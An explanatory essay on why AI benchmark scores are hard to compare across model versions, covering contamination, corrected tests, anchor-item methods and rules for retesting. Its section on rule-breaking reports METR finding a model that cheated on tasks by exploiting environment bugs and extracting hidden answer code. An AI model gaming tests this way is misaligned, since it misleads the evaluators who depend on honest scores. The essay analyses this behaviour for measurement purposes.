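Between releases of a model, a developer may change its reinforcement learning, but the new version may also be larger, be trained on more data or run in a different harness. If it scores higher on an old test, it is better at that test, but no system has learned from repeating it. Newer models' higher starting scores in Epoch AI's board game were this kind of difference between systems.

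Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats at every model release. The company gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the program, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

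The models improve their programs within a session, but each model starts the same task from the beginning, so the rise from 3 to 52 is a difference between models. Anthropic warns against relying on the multiples, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and considers the comparison between models more informative. That comparison also depends on whether it measures speed or time saved. If the original program takes 52 minutes, Opus 4's version takes about 17 and Mythos Preview's takes one. Mythos Preview's version is 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, but it saves 51 minutes instead of 35, which is about 46% more.

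Anthropic measured all this itself, and its article omits how long each model had and how much the results varied between runs. Outsiders can check a company's figures more easily when the test is public. Epoch AI checked the scores that AI companies reported on GPQA, a public set of science questions, against its own. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a reported score had to differ by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as a discrepancy.

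### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that decide whether the fix works. After the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI examined why models still failed the remaining problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

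The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that fixed every bug correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that limit. The limit may be lower, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3.

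A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. These problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month rise. Memory could have caused the rise, but this doesn't show that it did, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

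OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identifier. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen in training, but doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores.

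OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too.

### A corrected set of problems

Correcting a faulty test also makes earlier and later scores hard to compare, because they come from different tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems in advanced mathematics, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

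OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 35.4%. On the corrected set, GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Comparing GPT-5.5's original score with Fable 5's score on the corrected set would make Fable 5's lead look like 53 points instead of 13.

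The correction can explain most of GPT-5.5's jump, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the others, which numbered 48 before the correction and 41 after it. GPT-5.5's 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48. Even if it had first failed all seven removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, and then solved all 12 after the correction, its score would have risen only to 29 of 41, or 71%. The last few points would still need another cause, such as chance or a higher reasoning setting.

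Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 12 June that all scores rose on the new version of FrontierMath but that models ranked in a similar order. The old scores were therefore a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much each model could do.

### Rule-breaking

Even when the problems stay the same, the result can depend on which successes the evaluator accepts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. A model typically attempts each of about 230 tasks eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail (METR, 2026). METR then fits a curve to the results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer.

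In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

An invented example shows how much it can matter how cheating attempts are counted. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. The horizon is the task length at which a curve through the two success rates crosses 50%. The right-hand column gives METR's actual estimates for Sol, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

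| Cheating counts as | Success on 16-hour tasks (invented) | Horizon (invented) | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 8.5 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Nothing (attempt discarded) | 50% | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Success | 60% | 50 hours | Over 270 hours |

In the example, a fifth of the attempts on long tasks changes the estimate sixfold. The 50-hour figure is also an extrapolation, since no task was longer than 16 hours. METR likewise says 270 hours is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements.

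METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts makes a model look better than it is if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For Sol, discarding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

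Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Such a comparison can mislead even when the same rule is used for every version, because versions differ in how often they cheat. If a new version is as skilled as the old one but cheats more, the usual rule will show a decline.

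METR published all three estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. Evaluators could also publish the number of honest successes, failures and cheating attempts for each task, which would let others apply their own rule.

### Making versions comparable

When a test changes, the most direct way to keep results comparable is to run the old models on the new test. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as the GPT-4 version's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from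 165 days to 131.

METR had also changed its testing software. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The differences were fairly small, although two models scored significantly higher with the old software.

Old models are not always rerun when a test suite changes. METR had estimates for 33 models on the old suite but left 19 of them out of the new one. Some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had never been near the frontier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore lists results from the two suites separately. A model may also change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes in its safety documentation that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly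 from the scores it published at launch.

Small corrections need less work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the institute found faults in two problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded its stored answers. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%. The other models kept their old scores, which a single problem could have raised by only about two points.

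If rerunning every old model is impossible, anchor items can link two tests. These are questions that appear in both, and statistical models known as item response theory use them to put all the questions on one scale. In the simplest such model, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* sets it out, the outcome depends on two numbers:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ + β

Here θ is the system's overall performance and β is how easy the question is. Suppose an old system answers 50% of the anchor items correctly and 50% of the other questions on the old test. A new system answers 73% of the anchor items and 50% of the new questions. A score of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0 and 73% to log-odds of 1, so the new system's θ is higher by 1. The new questions are harder than the old ones by the same amount, and the old system would be expected to answer only 27% of them. Comparing the two systems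 without the anchor items would miss the improvement, because both score 50% on the remaining questions.

Anchor items can also shorten a test. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses a method that groups a benchmark's questions into 100 clusters by how earlier models answered them, and takes one question from each. A new model answers only these 100, and the researchers estimate its ability while holding the questions' difficulties fixed.

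This works only if the difficulty of the anchor items stays fixed. If the items leak into training data, they become easier for later models, and the method will overstate progress. The simple formula also implies that a better model has a better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that models can differ systematically in which questions they do well on, so anchor items that happen to suit one company's models will make those models look better than they are.

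*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for unstable questions by comparing English tests with their translations. It uses the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least as anchors, then checks whether each remaining question has become unexpectedly hard or easy. An evaluator could use the same method to compare an old and a new generation of models, since a question that has become much easier than expected from the anchors may have leaked. If all the questions leaked together, however, the anchors would become easier too, and the check would not detect the leak.

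Fresh questions avoid that problem if the evaluator keeps them secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring in the original version, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI can see and 55% of those held out, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. In the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, which Epoch AI could check by comparing how other companies' models do on each.

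Running each version once on the same problems gives only weak evidence of which problems the new version has learned to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch AI's harness. Each run solved six problems, but together they solved eight, so each solved two that the other missed. If these had been runs of two successive versions, the newer one would have appeared to gain the ability to solve two problems and lose the ability to solve two others.

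### Records from daily use

Benchmarks don't show whether systems improve at the work people actually give them. Anthropic has published records from its employees' use of Claude Code. Another copy of Claude judges a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

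These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the company released several new models during those months. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether a single agent with a memory improves over weeks of work. Anthropic sorts tasks by difficulty but acknowledges that changes in workload can affect success rates in the short term.

Users may also have learned which tasks to give Claude Code and how to describe them, since it had been available for over a year by May 2026. Suppose an agent that never improves completes 80% of well-described tasks and 20% of vaguely described ones. If the share of well-described tasks rises from 10% to 90%, its success rate rises from 26% to 74%. A shift that large in six months is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the increase.

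If an agent that keeps notes performs better after two months, the notes may not be the reason. Its later tasks might be easier, its users might give better instructions, or the provider might have replaced the underlying model without telling anyone. To measure the effect of the notes, a company could rerun a sample of tasks from the eighth week with and without them, using the same version of the model. The reruns require a copy of the working environment so that the agent doesn't repeat real actions, such as emailing a customer. To detect unannounced model updates, the company could also run a small fixed test every week with empty notes, since the notes couldn't cause a change in that score.

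In one study, Anthropic replayed real work to compare models, not to test memory. It collected 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea to the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

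Every model was tested on the same moments, so changing tasks can't explain the difference. Chance is harder to rule out, because with 129 moments and no allowance for pairing, the 13-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that the model usually has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

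### When a changed system needs a new test

A developer can't repeat every safety test after every small change, so it needs a rule for when to test again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which has since been replaced, required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of further training and better elicitation methods had accumulated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, as well as major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

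A weakness of the rule about unexpected increases is that somebody has to run at least a quick test to notice one. An outside evaluator can help by checking both the score and how the model has changed. METR had already evaluated GPT-5 when it examined the similar GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found no changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access that would matter for the risks in question, and judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A range that wide could hide a substantial improvement, so the judgement depended heavily on what METR knew about how the model had changed.

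An agent that improves through its notes, like the one in *Learning on the Job*, may not meet any of these conditions, because it can improve without new training or a new model. The trigger for retesting such an agent would have to depend on what it has accumulated, such as a certain number of hours of work or stored procedures, and the new test would have to include its saved state.

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at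 the first assessment. Under the amendments of July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the tests in the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

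Such plans work well for a program that a manufacturer retrains once a year on new scans. They are harder to write for an agent that adds to its notes every day, because nobody can list in advance what it will write down. The plan could instead limit which tasks the notes can affect and require the manufacturer to restore an earlier copy of the notes whenever the agent's score on a fixed set of tests falls below an agreed level.
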